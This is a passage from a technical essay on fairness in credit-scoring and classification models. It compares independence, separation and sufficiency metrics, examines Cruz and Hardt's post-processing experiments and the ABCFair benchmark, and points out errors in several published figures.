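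Fairness gaps can rise and fall together even where impossibility results show that they cannot all reach zero. The correlation that Kozodoi and colleagues report is therefore compatible with those results, though they write that it contradicts the theoretical intuition that fairness criteria exclude one another.

The correlations don't justify dropping sufficiency. Its correlation with separation is −0.13, so a lender can infer almost nothing about how models rank on sufficiency from how they rank on separation. Kozodoi and colleagues can use a single criterion because they have already argued that sufficiency suits lending poorly, but a lender who disagrees still needs the sufficiency column.

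### What the 0.95 measures

The correlation between independence and separation depends on how a study measures separation. Kozodoi and colleagues measure it with SP, which is half the absolute value of the sum of the gaps in false and true positive rates.

The formula needs checking because the journal version contains a misprint. In the notes to their code, Kozodoi and colleagues warn that the group subscripts in the last term of one equation should be swapped, and direct readers to the preprint, which gives SP in terms of false negative rates. Moldovan reproduces their separation metric with those subscripts reversed, which suggests that this is the misprinted equation. The reversed version would give the lender a gap of 1.7 points instead of 6.7.

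The published results fit the preprint's formula better. On the PAKDD data, the unconstrained model had a separation gap of 40.7 points. Under the reversed formula, the gaps in true and false positive rates would have to differ by 81 points. If the model did no worse than chance in either age group, its approval rate in one of them would have to be at least 81 points higher among repayers than among defaulters, and credit models are rarely anywhere near that accurate.

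Opposite gaps still cancel in the correct formula, which is the weakness described earlier. For example, SP is zero when the gap is +0.2 in false positive rates and −0.2 in true positive rates.

The formula also has a close link to independence, which Kozodoi and colleagues do not discuss. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If the base rate is one half in both groups, the gap in selection rates is

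|½ × (TPR of B − TPR of A) + ½ × (FPR of B − FPR of A)|

This is exactly SP, so on such data the two columns would contain the same numbers, and their correlation would be 1 for any set of models with different gaps.

An extreme case from Rivas and Frank shows how large a disparity the two numbers can fail to reflect. If the base rate is one half in both groups, a classifier could be right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other. It would select half of each group, so independence would hold. SP would also be zero, even though the true and false positive rates would each differ by 100 points between the groups, in opposite directions.

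Real credit data are less extreme. Between 67% and 96% of applicants in the seven datasets repaid, so the selection gap gives more weight to true positive rates than SP does, and it also includes a component due to unequal base rates. The overlap between the formulas therefore cannot fully explain the 0.95 correlation. Some of the agreement probably reflects processors that move both error rates in the same direction, as in *Software Fairness Dilemma*. But the overlap still makes the correlation weaker evidence than it appears, and the average odds difference in that study has the same overlap.

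The larger of the two error-rate gaps is a better test of separation, since it reaches zero only when both do. The two grids used earlier to illustrate single-criterion evaluation show the difference. In both, the independence processor leaves a gap of 4 points in selection rates. The larger error-rate gap is 15 points in grid 1 and 6.7 in grid 2, but SP is 6.7 points in both. Judged by SP, the two processors would look equally good. Kozodoi and colleagues have published their code and results files, so other researchers could recompute the correlation with a metric in which the two error-rate gaps cannot cancel each other out.

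Even with the cancelling metric, the criteria do not always agree. For the unconstrained model and the six methods shown earlier on Moldovan's Romanian loans, the rank correlation is only 0.07 between the size of the selection gap and the size of the average odds difference (SP with its sign). Reject option classification has the smallest selection gap of the seven, at 1.0 point, but the second-largest average odds difference, at 15.3. Seven models from one dataset are too few to estimate a correlation well, but they show that a lender could choose a model for independence and get one of the worst for separation.

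### When closing one gap reverses another

Splitting the selection gap into three parts also shows when the criteria should stop agreeing. While group A is ahead on every rate, favouring group B narrows all the gaps. As the selection gap approaches zero, however, the part due to unequal base rates stays positive for any model that approves repayers more often than defaulters. The two error-rate parts must then add up to a negative number to offset it, so group B must overtake group A on at least one error rate.

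Rivas and Frank observed this on the Adult census data, where men had the higher selection rate. They trained logistic regression and a small neural network to withstand small deliberate changes to the inputs, and limited the gap between men's and women's average predicted scores. They then tightened the limit in five steps and tested the models on altered inputs.

| Model | Limit | Selection gap, points | True positive gap, points |
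|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Loosest | 15.4 | +9.8 |
| Logistic regression | Tightest | 0.3 | −19.9 |
| Neural network | Loosest | 14.8 | +1.8 |
| Neural network | Tightest | 2.9 | −22.5 |

Positive gaps favour men. Under the tightest limit, logistic regression almost satisfied independence, but it correctly identified high-earning women about 20 percentage points more often than high-earning men. Someone who judged these models only by their selection gaps would therefore choose the tightest limit, even though a looser one came closer to equal opportunity.

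On unaltered inputs, a mid-range limit cut the neural network's selection gap from 18.3 to 10.0 points. The true positive gap went from +8.7 to −8.7, so it stayed the same size but put the other group at a disadvantage. A study that reported only absolute values would show no effect on equal opportunity.

The exact point of reversal is uncertain because each result is an average over three data splits, with standard deviations of about 5 points in the true positive gap. The gap changed sign in 18 of 24 series. The experiment also covers only one dataset and one pair of groups. But the gap shifts by 24 to 30 points between the loosest and tightest limits, which is much more than it varies between splits, and this shift follows arithmetically from unequal base rates.

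Lenders can therefore infer little about the choice among models with narrow gaps from a high correlation among models with wide ones. In the study by Kozodoi and colleagues, the unconstrained model's average independence gap ranged from 12 to 43 points across the datasets, so there was a lot of room to improve on both criteria before they had to conflict.

### Can a few metrics represent the rest?

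Some researchers have tried to reduce the number of metrics to a few rather than one. *Fair Enough* (2021) clusters 26 fairness metrics for classifiers by their behaviour on seven datasets, and proposes measuring a few metrics to cover a wider range of fairness notions. Where the metrics in a cluster disagree, an analyst can choose one whose result counts as "fair" and one whose result counts as "unfair". *Finding Representative Group Fairness Metrics Using Correlation Estimations* (2021) uses correlations for the same purpose.

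The results in *Fair Enough* show why one cluster of criteria cannot stand in for another. Six of the seven datasets were unfair by the average odds difference, but all seven were fair by two indices of between-group inequality borrowed from economics. Part of this disagreement may come from the cut-offs. Such indices depend roughly on the square of the difference between group averages, so a moderate gap produces a very small number that falls within a fixed tolerance.

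Clusters also depend on the models and datasets used to produce them. Two metrics may share a cluster because every processor tested moved approvals in the same direction, and they may separate when someone tests a processor that does not. A researcher who wants to leave out a metric because it clusters with another would first have to compute it for methods and data like their own.

Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, approaches the question from the other side, with an index of how much metrics conflict. The Fairness Disagreement Index starts from each group's accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate. It rescales each measure to run from 0 to 1 across the groups, then compares every pair of measures i and j:

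FDI = average over pairs of (½ × D_ij + ½ × R_ij)

D_ij is the average difference between the two rescaled values for a group, and R_ij is the average difference between the group's ranks on the two measures. Zero means complete agreement. The index was between 1.10 and 1.14 for a face recognition model at the five cut-offs listed, and between 0.99 and 1.05 for a second model. Alsayed interprets values above 1 as substantial disagreement.

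These values are poor evidence that fairness metrics disagree, because the published formula uses both accuracy, where higher is better, and error rates, where lower is better, without reversing either scale. In Alsayed's example, every measure ranks the four groups in the same order, from group A, with the highest accuracy and lowest error rates, to group D, with the lowest accuracy and highest error rates. Yet the formula gives an index of 0.91. Replacing accuracy with its complement, the overall error rate, lowers the index to 0.02.

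The example's figures are also inconsistent. Accuracy is a weighted average of the shares of correct answers among positive and negative cases, so with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 3%, group A's accuracy must be between 95% and 97%. The table gives 90%. Alsayed also assigned people to groups by the first letter of their names, so the study cannot show how often metrics disagree about real demographic groups. An index of this kind could still help someone compare classifiers if all the measures pointed in the same direction.

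### Difference or ratio?

Even within one criterion, the choice between a difference and a ratio can change whether a model passes. Suppose a lender tests two models against two common standards, a difference in selection rates of at most 10 percentage points and a ratio of at least 0.8. The ratios below divide the smaller rate by the larger.

| Approval rates, groups A and B | Difference, points | Ratio of approval rates | Ratio of refusal rates |
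|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 75% | 15 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 20% and 12% | 8 | 0.60 | 0.91 |

The first model fails on the difference and passes on the ratio. The second does the opposite, so the two measures rank the models in opposite orders. Counting refusals instead of approvals makes the first model fail on the ratio and the second pass, but doesn't change the difference for either model.

*Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) finds that three measures of bias can each rank five face recognition classifiers differently, based on published results: the difference in error rates, the ratio of error rates, and a measure derived from sample size.

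*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) argues for comparing groups by ratios rather than differences. If one group's error rate is 1% and the other's is 3%, the difference is only 2 points, but people in the second group face three times the risk. The same 2-point difference between 41% and 43% is much smaller in relative terms. Ratios also match legal standards such as the 80 percent rule.

One argument against ratios is that they are harder to interpret, and *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* reports that one researcher advises against using them for this reason. Ratios also become unstable when rates are low. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes this problem in face verification, where a tiny difference can produce an enormous ratio if the best group's error rate is close to zero. Dividing by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, instead of by the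 lowest rate, makes the measure more stable.

Than's own remedy is to divide the second group's error rate by the first group's rate or by a minimum c, whichever is larger. With c at 1%, error rates of 0.1% and 0.4% give 0.4 instead of a ratio of 4, because both are too low to matter much. Rates of 0.1% and 5% still give 5, which flags a serious disparity. Choosing c requires a judgement about which error rates are negligible, and that will differ between a loan and a medical diagnosis.

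The meaning of a ratio also depends on what the model predicts. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) covers one dataset where a positive prediction means that a law student will pass the bar exam and two where it means that a borrower will default. For the students, a ratio below 0.8 means that the model predicts success less often for the minority group. For the borrowers, the harmful ratios are those above 1, which mean that the model predicts default more often for the disadvantaged group. A lender that checked only whether the ratio was at least 0.8 would pass a model that predicted default twice as often for that group.

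Researchers can spare readers most of these choices by publishing each group's base rate, true positive rate and false positive rate. These determine the selection rate and the positive predictive value, so a reader can calculate the gap for any of the three criteria as a difference or a ratio. The reader can also see which group has the higher value and whether two gaps have cancelled each other out.

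## What changes when methods share a base model and a level of slack?

Even complete error rates for each group don't explain why one model has fewer errors or a smaller gap between groups than another. The cause may be the fairness method, but Cruz and Hardt name two others that had distorted earlier comparisons with post-processing. The methods started from base models of different accuracy, and they satisfied the fairness criterion to different degrees. Either difference can make the worse method look better.

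### How the worse method can win

Suppose the lender's original decisions come from a logistic regression. The table compares post-processing with a fairness penalty added during training. As in the earlier grids, the separation gap is the larger of the two error-rate gaps. The results for the penalty and gradient boosting are invented.

| Base model | Fairness method | Errors among 200 | Separation gap, points |
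|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 42 | 8.3 |
| Logistic regression | Post-processing, exact equality | 46.9 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | Post-processing, 5 points of slack | 43.6 | 5 |
| Logistic regression | Penalty | 45 | 5 |
| Gradient boosting | None | 36 | 9 |
| Gradient boosting | Post-processing, 5 points of slack | 38 | 5 |
| Gradient boosting | Penalty | 40 | 5 |

With logistic regression, post-processing makes fewer errors than the penalty when both leave a gap of 5 points, 43.6 compared with 45. Exact post-processing with the equalized odds processor makes 46.9 errors, but it closes the gap completely. To leave a 5-point gap instead, the lender only has to refuse a random 4% of the group A applicants it would have approved. This lowers group A's true positive rate from 83.3% to 80% and its false positive rate from 25% to 24%, while group B's decisions stay the same.

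A study might instead compare the penalty on gradient boosting with post-processing on logistic regression, both with 5 points of slack. The penalty would make fewer errors, 40 against 43.6, but only because gradient boosting predicts better. Post-processing makes 38 errors when it is also applied to gradient boosting.

### Post-processing to a chosen slack

Exact equality was the usual target for post-processing because Hardt and colleagues had provided a simple and efficient way to achieve it. Popular software had no efficient method for approximate equality, so Cruz and Hardt wrote one and released it as the error-parity package.

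Their method starts from each group's ROC curve. Choosing at random between cut-offs, as in the exact version, lets a lender reach any point in the curve's convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains the curve. The method chooses one point in each group's hull, with false positive rate F and true positive rate T, to minimise the total cost of errors:

Σ over groups g of [c₁ × N₀(g) × F(g) + c₂ × N₁(g) × (1 − T(g))]

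Here N₀(g) and N₁(g) are the numbers of people in group g with the bad and good outcomes, and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of a false positive and a false negative. For every pair of groups g and h, the points must satisfy

|F(g) − F(h)| ≤ r and |T(g) − T(h)| ≤ r

where r is the slack. A hull calculated from a finite dataset is a polygon, so the cost and all the constraints are linear. Standard software can solve a linear program of this kind in a few seconds.

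When r is zero, every group must have the same pair of rates, so the chosen point must lie inside all the hulls. This can force every group but one below its best achievable accuracy, often through random decisions. A positive r lets each group stay closer to its own best point. In an example that Cruz and Hardt plot, a slack of 5 points removes the need for randomness.

### Removing the constraint

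To compare base models, a researcher also needs to know how accurate a fairness-trained model would be without its constraint. Cruz and Hardt estimate this by "unprocessing" the model, which means running the same program with no limit on the gap, so that each group gets the cut-off with the lowest classification loss.

If fairness training lowered accuracy mainly by shifting one group's scores relative to another's, new cut-offs can undo the shift and recover the lost accuracy. But new cut-offs can't repair damage to the ranking of applicants within a group, so a model with that damage stays less accurate.

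Unprocessing should barely change a model that had no fairness training. Such models tend to be calibrated within each group, and Cruz and Hardt prove that the best cut-off for a calibrated score is c₁ / (c₁ + c₂) in every group. With equal costs this is 0.5, because approving an applicant with less than a 50% chance of repaying is more likely to be an error than refusing them.

After unprocessing, a researcher can compare any two models without a constraint, then post-process both to the same slack r and compare them again. Cruz and Hardt did this on an income-prediction task for several pairs in which one model was more accurate and the other had a smaller gap. The model with higher unprocessed accuracy also did better after post-processing, at every level of slack.

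### Eleven thousand models

The main experiment combined five fairness methods with four base models wherever the software allowed it:

| Fairness method | Base models | Pairings |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gradient boosting, random forest, neural network, logistic regression | 4 |
| Learned fair representations | All four | 4 |
| Correlation remover, which strips features of their correlation with the group | All four | 4 |
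| Exponentiated gradient reduction | All four | 4 |
| Grid search reduction | All except the neural network | 3 |
| FairGBM, a version of gradient boosting with fairness constraints | Gradient boosting | 1 |

Cruz and Hardt trained each of the 20 pairings with 50 random choices of settings, so each run of a task produced 1,000 models. Five tasks used census data on 0.6 to 2.3 million people each to predict income, commuting time, public health insurance coverage, changes of address and employment. They ran each census task twice, once with four racial groups and once with only the two largest. Another 1,000 models predicted heavy use of medical services from a survey of about 49,000 people, bringing the total to 11,000.

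For each task, they trained the models on 60% of the census data, unprocessed them on a validation set and picked the most accurate one without considering fairness. They then post-processed that model to every level of slack in steps of one percentage point and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on a separate test set. The post-processed versions matched or beat every other model at every level of slack, within 95% confidence intervals.

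The test favored the rival methods, because their results include whichever of 1,000 models did best on the test data, even by luck, while post-processing used one model chosen beforehand. The census samples are also large enough for a match between methods to be meaningful. The smallest test set has about 120,000 people, so the sampling error in accuracy is only about a quarter of a percentage point either way.

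Other parts of the experiment provide weaker evidence. With two racial groups, the most accurate model already had a gap below 10 points on four of the five census tasks and below 1 point on two of them, so there was little gap left for any method to reduce. The medical survey had the widest confidence intervals, so a rival method could have been somewhat better there without a detectable difference.

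Fairness training may still be useful. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method: the correlation remover for commuting time and employment, and grid search for changes of address. Chance may explain part of this, because five of the six pairings that use gradient boosting include a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt also suggest that some fairness methods benefit from more computation. Exponentiated gradient and grid search take 10 to 100 times as long to train as the base model, while post-processing adds little time.

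### One column of the grid

The experiment suggests that someone who wants separation can look for accurate scores instead of choosing among fairness methods, at least on data like these. It also compares methods at every level of slack, whereas the credit-scoring study by Kozodoi and colleagues gives one average gap per method. The equalized odds processor in that study lost a lot of profit, but it aimed for exact equality, so the result does not show how much profit would be lost by post-processing to a moderate gap.

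The experiment leaves the columns for independence and sufficiency empty. Slack affects those columns too, as the lender's logistic regression shows:

| Separation gap, points | Selection rate gap | Positive predictive value gap |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3 (no post-processing) | 18.0 | 11.9 |
| 5 | 15.6 | 11.9 |
| 0 | 10.6 | 14.4 |

With 5 points of slack, the lender refuses some of group A's approved applicants at random, which doesn't change the share of those still approved who would repay. To close the gap completely, it must also approve some group B applicants it had refused, few of whom would repay. A study of side effects therefore has to hold the slack constant, just as a study of accuracy does.

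Researchers could fill the column for independence in the same way. A group's selection rate is a weighted sum of its true and false positive rates, so a limit on the gap in selection rates is one more linear constraint. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites a proof that group-specific thresholds are optimal when groups must have equal selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates.

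Sufficiency requires a different procedure. The same work cites Baumann and colleagues' finding that the best rule for equal positive predictive values may set an upper limit on the score in one group and a lower limit in another. With an upper limit, a lender would approve a group's riskier applicants and refuse its safest ones, to bring the group's repayment rate down to the other group's. Few lenders would want such a rule, even if it were the best one that satisfied the criterion.

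*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) goes further by limiting several gaps at once. It adjusts each group's pair of error rates to bring the gaps in selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate and predictive value within 5 or 10 points. When the limits cannot all be met, it relaxes them as little as possible. A method like this could help fill a grid at matched slack, provided researchers measure the gaps on data not used to fit the adjustment.

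### Why good scores matter

Theory gives a reason to expect Cruz and Hardt's result. The bound that Hardt and colleagues proved limits the expected loss after post-processing to

loss of the best classifier that satisfies separation + 2√2 × d

where d measures the distance between the score and the ideal one. For each group and outcome, it compares the shares of people that the two scores place above the same cut-off, and takes the largest difference. If d is 0.01, the bound allows about 2.8 extra errors per 100 people, so a rival could still win by a few points. Cruz and Hardt think that gradient boosting comes close to the ideal score on tabular data, which would explain why they found no such rival.

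Post-processing can fail badly when the base model discards useful information. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which half of the people have the good outcome. In one version, group membership matches the outcome for 95% of people, and a feature X matches it for 90%. Given the outcome, X is unrelated to the group.

A classifier that outputs only decisions and minimises errors uses only group membership, approving everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Adjusting those decisions cannot recover the information in X, so post-processing for separation has to give everyone the same chance of approval and is wrong half the time. Deciding by X alone satisfies separation and is wrong for only 10% of people.

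The failure disappears if the base model outputs accurate probabilities. In the favoured group, people have a 99% chance of the good outcome if X is favourable and 68% if it is not. In the other group, the chances are 32% and 1%. Cut-offs of 80% for the favoured group and 20% for the other reproduce the decisions based on X.

But probabilities don't help if the model can't use both inputs. Woodworth and colleagues show that a linear model restricted to few features may use only the group and not X, and post-processing then fails again. A lender that uses a simple scorecard has more reason to worry about this than one that uses gradient boosting.

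Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, cite a condition that reconciles the theory with the experiment. Globus-Harris and colleagues proved that post-processing matches in-processing if the base score is multicalibrated, meaning accurate for every subset of people that the competing models could pick out. The score that ignores X fails this condition because it gives everyone in the favoured group a 95% chance of the good outcome, though the true chance is 68% for those with an unfavourable X.

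Woodworth and colleagues recommend training with an approximate fairness constraint and then post-processing the result. Cruz and Hardt's winning procedure also had these two steps on the three census tasks where a fairness-trained model scored best. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) tests the combination more directly on census income data and a second tabular dataset. It trains a model until the separation gap falls below a set level, between 10 and 20 points, and then applies post-processing. The results generally lie between those of the two methods used separately, with slight improvements in some cases. Combining the methods is therefore worth testing but does not reliably improve results.

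### Later tests and apparent exceptions

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) estimated the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach at each separation gap. On Adult and COMPAS, an in-processor and a post-processor both came close to this limit when they started from a nearly ideal base model. Because the test used the same data for training and evaluation, it excludes sampling error and doesn't measure how the methods perform on new people. Still, it suggests that a good method has little left to gain on these datasets.

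Data quality had a larger effect. The ceiling fell when Wang and colleagues deleted up to 70% of one group's feature values and 10% of the other's. A lender with poor records for one group may therefore gain more from collecting better data than from changing its fairness method.

A result in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* seems to contradict Cruz and Hardt. On Adult, a model trained with the proposed penalty had an accuracy of 83.3% and an error-rate gap of 2.3 points, while a post-processed model had an accuracy of 80.3% and a gap of 2.1 points. The gaps are close, so slack probably explains little of the three-point difference in accuracy. But the base model might explain it, because the comparison includes no unprocessing. Post-processing the penalty model's own scores to a gap of 2.3 points would show whether the penalty did more than produce better scores.

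*Where to Intervene?* trains models on a different kind of data: artificial records generated under differential privacy, which adds noise to protect the people in the original data. Post-processing reduced the gaps most, and most reliably, for a given level of utility. Reject option classification was the most consistent method, while the results of a version of equalized odds designed to preserve calibration varied widely. The advantage therefore depends on the choice of post-processor as well as on the stage.

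Thresholds can also do harm when there is little data or the gap is already small. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* applies one threshold method to eight prediction problems. The method reduced the disparity in 9 of the 14 combinations of problem and model that began with a selection gap above 20 points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 that began below 5 points. The five failures among the 14 all reversed when the analysis either required a minimum group size or fitted the thresholds on held-out data. Cruz and Hardt's experiment did not have the held-out data problem, because they fitted their thresholds on a validation set.

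As a lender gradually reduces the slack, an individual applicant might lose approval and later regain it. *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions* (2019) finds such reversals on real data and proves that post-processing avoids them if the score is ideal given both the features and the group, and the lender can use random thresholds. Cruz and Hardt measured only group rates and accuracy, so their results can't show how often this happens.

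All of their data are tabular, and none concern lending. They left out the German Credit data because the dataset is small, dates from the 1970s and has coding problems that make it impossible to recover a person's sex. They did not test images or text, where base models may be further from ideal. They compared yes-or-no decisions, and the results may not hold for the scores themselves.

### When decisions may not use group membership

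The recommended method needs to know each applicant's group to choose a threshold. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) states that in many tightly regulated fields, separate thresholds based on protected characteristics are unlawful disparate treatment, and therefore uses one threshold for everyone. Even where the law allows separate thresholds, the lender may not know which group an applicant belongs to. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) argues that needing the sensitive attribute at decision time greatly limits the practical use of such methods.

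This objection limits who can use the recommendation, but it doesn't challenge Cruz and Hardt's measurements. A lender that is allowed to use group membership only in training needs a comparison of methods that all obey that restriction.

Post-processing is still possible under that restriction if the lender estimates the probability that an applicant belongs to each group. In Xian and Zhao's method, the lender chooses the decision d that minimises

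r(x, d) + Σ over groups k of g(x, k) × w(d, k)

For an applicant with features x, r is the expected error of the decision and g is the probability of belonging to group k. The weights w raise or lower the penalty on a decision for members of a group, and the algorithm sets them to bring the gap within the slack.

Suppose that independence requires a penalty of 0.10 for refusing someone in group B and none for group A. The lender would then approve a known member of group B with at least a 45% chance of repaying and a known member of group A with at least a 50% chance. If an applicant is only 70% likely to belong to group B, the penalty is 0.07 and the cut-off is 46.5%. Applicants who are really in group A get the same cut-off, so some of the help goes to them. For separation, the method needs the joint probability of group and outcome, which is harder to estimate.

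*Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) traces the unavoidable loss from this restriction to errors in predicting the group. If the allowed gap is too small, the loss can leave the classifier with no useful accuracy. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that the best rule also relies on group probabilities when there are several sensitive attributes. It gives both an in-processing and a post-processing algorithm to approximate that rule, so the restriction does not by itself decide which stage is better. Xian and Zhao report that their method outperforms existing in-processing and post-processing methods when the slack is small. It is uncertain whether a regulator would accept a rule that infers race or sex from other features.

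Separation itself can require treating the groups differently, so switching to in-processing does not always avoid the problem. Hardt and colleagues give an example in which repayment depends only on wealth, and one group is wealthier on average. A score based on wealth alone violates separation. The best score that satisfies it subtracts an amount that depends on the group, so two equally wealthy applicants from different groups receive different scores. If the lender is not allowed to use group membership, it must accept a gap in error rates or a less accurate score, whichever method it chooses.

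## Do the groups, the outputs and the labels used change which method wins?

Cruz and Hardt divided people by race, compared yes-or-no decisions, and scored them against recorded outcomes. A lender might also want to protect women and younger applicants, give its loan officers scores instead of decisions, or train on past approvals that it suspects were biased. Defrance and colleagues designed their benchmark, ABCFair, to test whether such choices change which method does best.

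### How ABCFair scores a method

ABCFair includes ten methods, four of them pre-processors. The data repairer weakens the link between the features and the group, label flipping changes some training labels, prevalence sampling draws more or fewer people from certain groups, and learned fair representations replaces the features with new ones that reveal less about the group. The five in-processors are the prejudice remover, LAFTR, exponentiated gradient reduction, and two penalties, Norm and KL-proj, from the software library fairret. The only post-processor is Error Parity, Cruz and Hardt's method of setting a separate threshold for each group. The underlying model is always a neural network, which the researchers tuned without any fairness method.

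The benchmark compares seven rates across groups: the selection rate, the true and false positive rates, the positive predictive value, the share of refused people who had the good outcome, accuracy, and the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate and the positive predictive value. For any of these rates, γ, the violation is

largest value over groups q of |γ(q) / γ(all) − 1|

where γ(q) is the group's rate and γ(all) is the rate for everyone. The lender in the running example approves 60% of group A, 42% of group B and 51% overall, so its violation of independence is |42/51 − 1|, or 0.18. Its true positive rates are 83.3%, 75% and 80% overall, so its violation of equal opportunity is 0.06.

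Every method has a setting that controls how strongly it pursues fairness. The researchers tried between 7 and 11 strengths per method on their main task and averaged the results for each strength over five random splits of the data. They then discarded every strength whose fairness violation exceeded a fixed limit k and reported the best performance among the rest. They measured performance by accuracy for decisions and by AUROC for scores, which is the same measure as the AUC in the credit-scoring study.

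A method gets no result if none of the strengths tested met the limit, though an untested strength might still have met it. The rule also uses test results to pick the winning strength, which favours methods with more strengths to choose from. This advantage should be small on a dataset of more than a million people.

The benchmark covers seven rates, two outputs and six datasets, one of which has two sets of labels to test against, so it can generate 98 tables of results. Three are printed in the paper, and the rest are online. All three printed tables use US census data to predict whether a person has public health insurance, with sex, age and race as the sensitive attributes.

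### From two groups to many

Many methods assume only two groups, one advantaged and one disadvantaged. Yang, Huang and Chang point out that theoretical work on the best possible fair classifier usually makes the same assumption. ABCFair also covers two formats for several attributes. The intersectional format treats each combination, such as younger women, as its own group. The parallel format compares women with men, and younger people with older people, but ignores the combinations.

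Suppose that a lender receives equal numbers of applications from four combinations of age and sex, and approves these shares:

| | Younger | Older | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Men | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the parallel format the violation is zero, because women, men, younger people and older people all have an approval rate of 50%. In the intersectional format it is 0.40, because the rate for younger women is 40% below the overall rate.

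The intersectional violation is never smaller than the parallel one. The rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for younger and older women, so one of those two rates must be at least as far from the overall rate as the rate for women is.

On the health insurance task, the unconstrained model looks almost fair with two groups but very unfair with intersectional groups. Its average scores violated independence by 0.046 with two groups, 0.17 with parallel groups and 0.48 with intersectional groups.

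Chance can cause part of such an increase, because the violation depends on the group furthest from the overall rate. If a combination contains only 25 people and its true approval rate is 50%, like everyone else's, its observed rate will typically be about 10 points too high or too low, which is a violation of 0.2. Chance probably matters little in a census sample of this size, but a small lender that divides its applicants by three attributes could choose a method because of a handful of people.

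### Scores and decisions produce different winners

KL-proj did best when the researchers measured independence on scores. It kept the unconstrained model's AUROC of 81.2% at every limit and in every group format, while Error Parity reached about 68% to 70% and learned fair representations reached 63%.

When they measured independence on decisions, Error Parity did best. The unconstrained model was 78.8% accurate. The table gives the accuracy of four methods in per cent, and a dash means no strength met the limit.

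| Groups | Limit k | Data repairer | KL-proj | Exponentiated gradient | Error Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.10 | 77.6 | 78.8 | 72.3 | 78.9 |
| Parallel | 0.50 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 72.3 | 78.9 |
| Parallel | 0.30 | – | – | 72.3 | 78.3 |
| Parallel | 0.10 | – | – | 49.6 | 77.5 |
| Intersectional | 1.00 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 72.3 | 78.8 |
| Intersectional | 0.75 | 77.1 | – | 72.3 | 78.8 |
| Intersectional | 0.50 | – | – | 72.3 | 78.3 |

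With two groups and a limit of 0.10, most of the ten methods have nearly the same accuracy, so a lender could choose almost any of them. With parallel groups and a limit of 0.30, only Error Parity and exponentiated gradient meet the limit, and Error Parity is six points more accurate. Neither of the fairret penalties meets it, although they are the only methods in the benchmark that can target parallel groups directly. A method that controls the gaps between combinations also controls the parallel gaps, which may be how Error Parity met the limit.

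Some of these limits allow large disparities. When k is 0.50, one group's approval rate could be half the overall rate while another's is 1.5 times the overall rate. Only a limit of about 0.11 or lower guarantees that a lender meets the 80 percent rule.

A cut-off can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in decisions, which explains why KL-proj can do well on scores and badly on decisions. Suppose two groups are the same size, and everyone in group A scores 0.55 while everyone in group B scores 0.45. Each group's average score is 10% away from the overall average, so the violation is 0.10. If a lender approves everyone above 0.50, it approves all of group A and none of group B, and the violation is 1.

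Error Parity's AUROC is low for a different reason. AUROC measures ranking, and the method's decisions sort people into only two ranks, so their AUROC is the average of the true positive rate and the share of bad risks refused. For the lender's original decisions these are 80% and 78%, which gives 79%, however good the underlying scores were. Defrance and colleagues note that Error Parity and exponentiated gradient lost AUROC even at the loosest limits, which allowed about as much violation as the unconstrained model showed. The loss is therefore poor evidence of how much fairness constraints reduce performance. It does matter to a lender whose loan officers want a score, because Error Parity does not provide one.

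Exponentiated gradient also trails by more than six points of accuracy when the fairness limit hardly restricts it, so the constraint is unlikely to be the reason. The reason may be how the method trains its model. Training an unconstrained model the same way would test this.

In the results for decisions, the unconstrained model's violation is given as 0.31 for intersectional groups and 0.50 for parallel groups. One of these numbers must be wrong, because the intersectional violation can never be smaller than the parallel one. Swapping them would not solve the problem. If the intersectional violation were 0.50, the unconstrained model would easily meet the limit of 0.75, and so should any method at a very low strength, but seven of the ten methods have no result at that limit. Most of those seven first qualify at 1.00, so the true intersectional violation is probably close to 1. The 0.31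 may be a copying error, since the same number appears as the intersectional violation of equal opportunity for scores.

### Results on a criterion the method does not target

Pre-processors often missed the strictest limits. None of the four pre-processors met a limit of 0.30 for decisions with parallel groups. For scores with parallel groups, the data repairer, label flipping and prevalence sampling met none of the equal opportunity limits. Learned fair representations met some, with an AUROC of 63%.

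The prejudice remover and LAFTR did better on equal opportunity, although neither can target it directly. The prejudice remover still had an AUROC of 79.2% under limits for both intersectional and parallel groups. LAFTR was less consistent. Its AUROC was 80.8% with two groups but fell to 74.6% under a limit for intersectional groups and 70.7% under one for parallel groups.

Defrance and colleagues suggest that these two methods reach bias at a "deeper" level than pre-processing does. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation. Gaps in selection rates and true positive rates tend to shrink together, so a method that strongly reduces the first gap will often reduce the second. The pre-processors reduced the first gap less, so they would be expected to reduce the second less too.

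### When the labels themselves are biased

All of these comparisons treat the recorded label as correct, but in many datasets the label is an earlier human decision. If a bank's staff used to refuse creditworthy women, a model is scored as more accurate for repeating those refusals than for correcting them.

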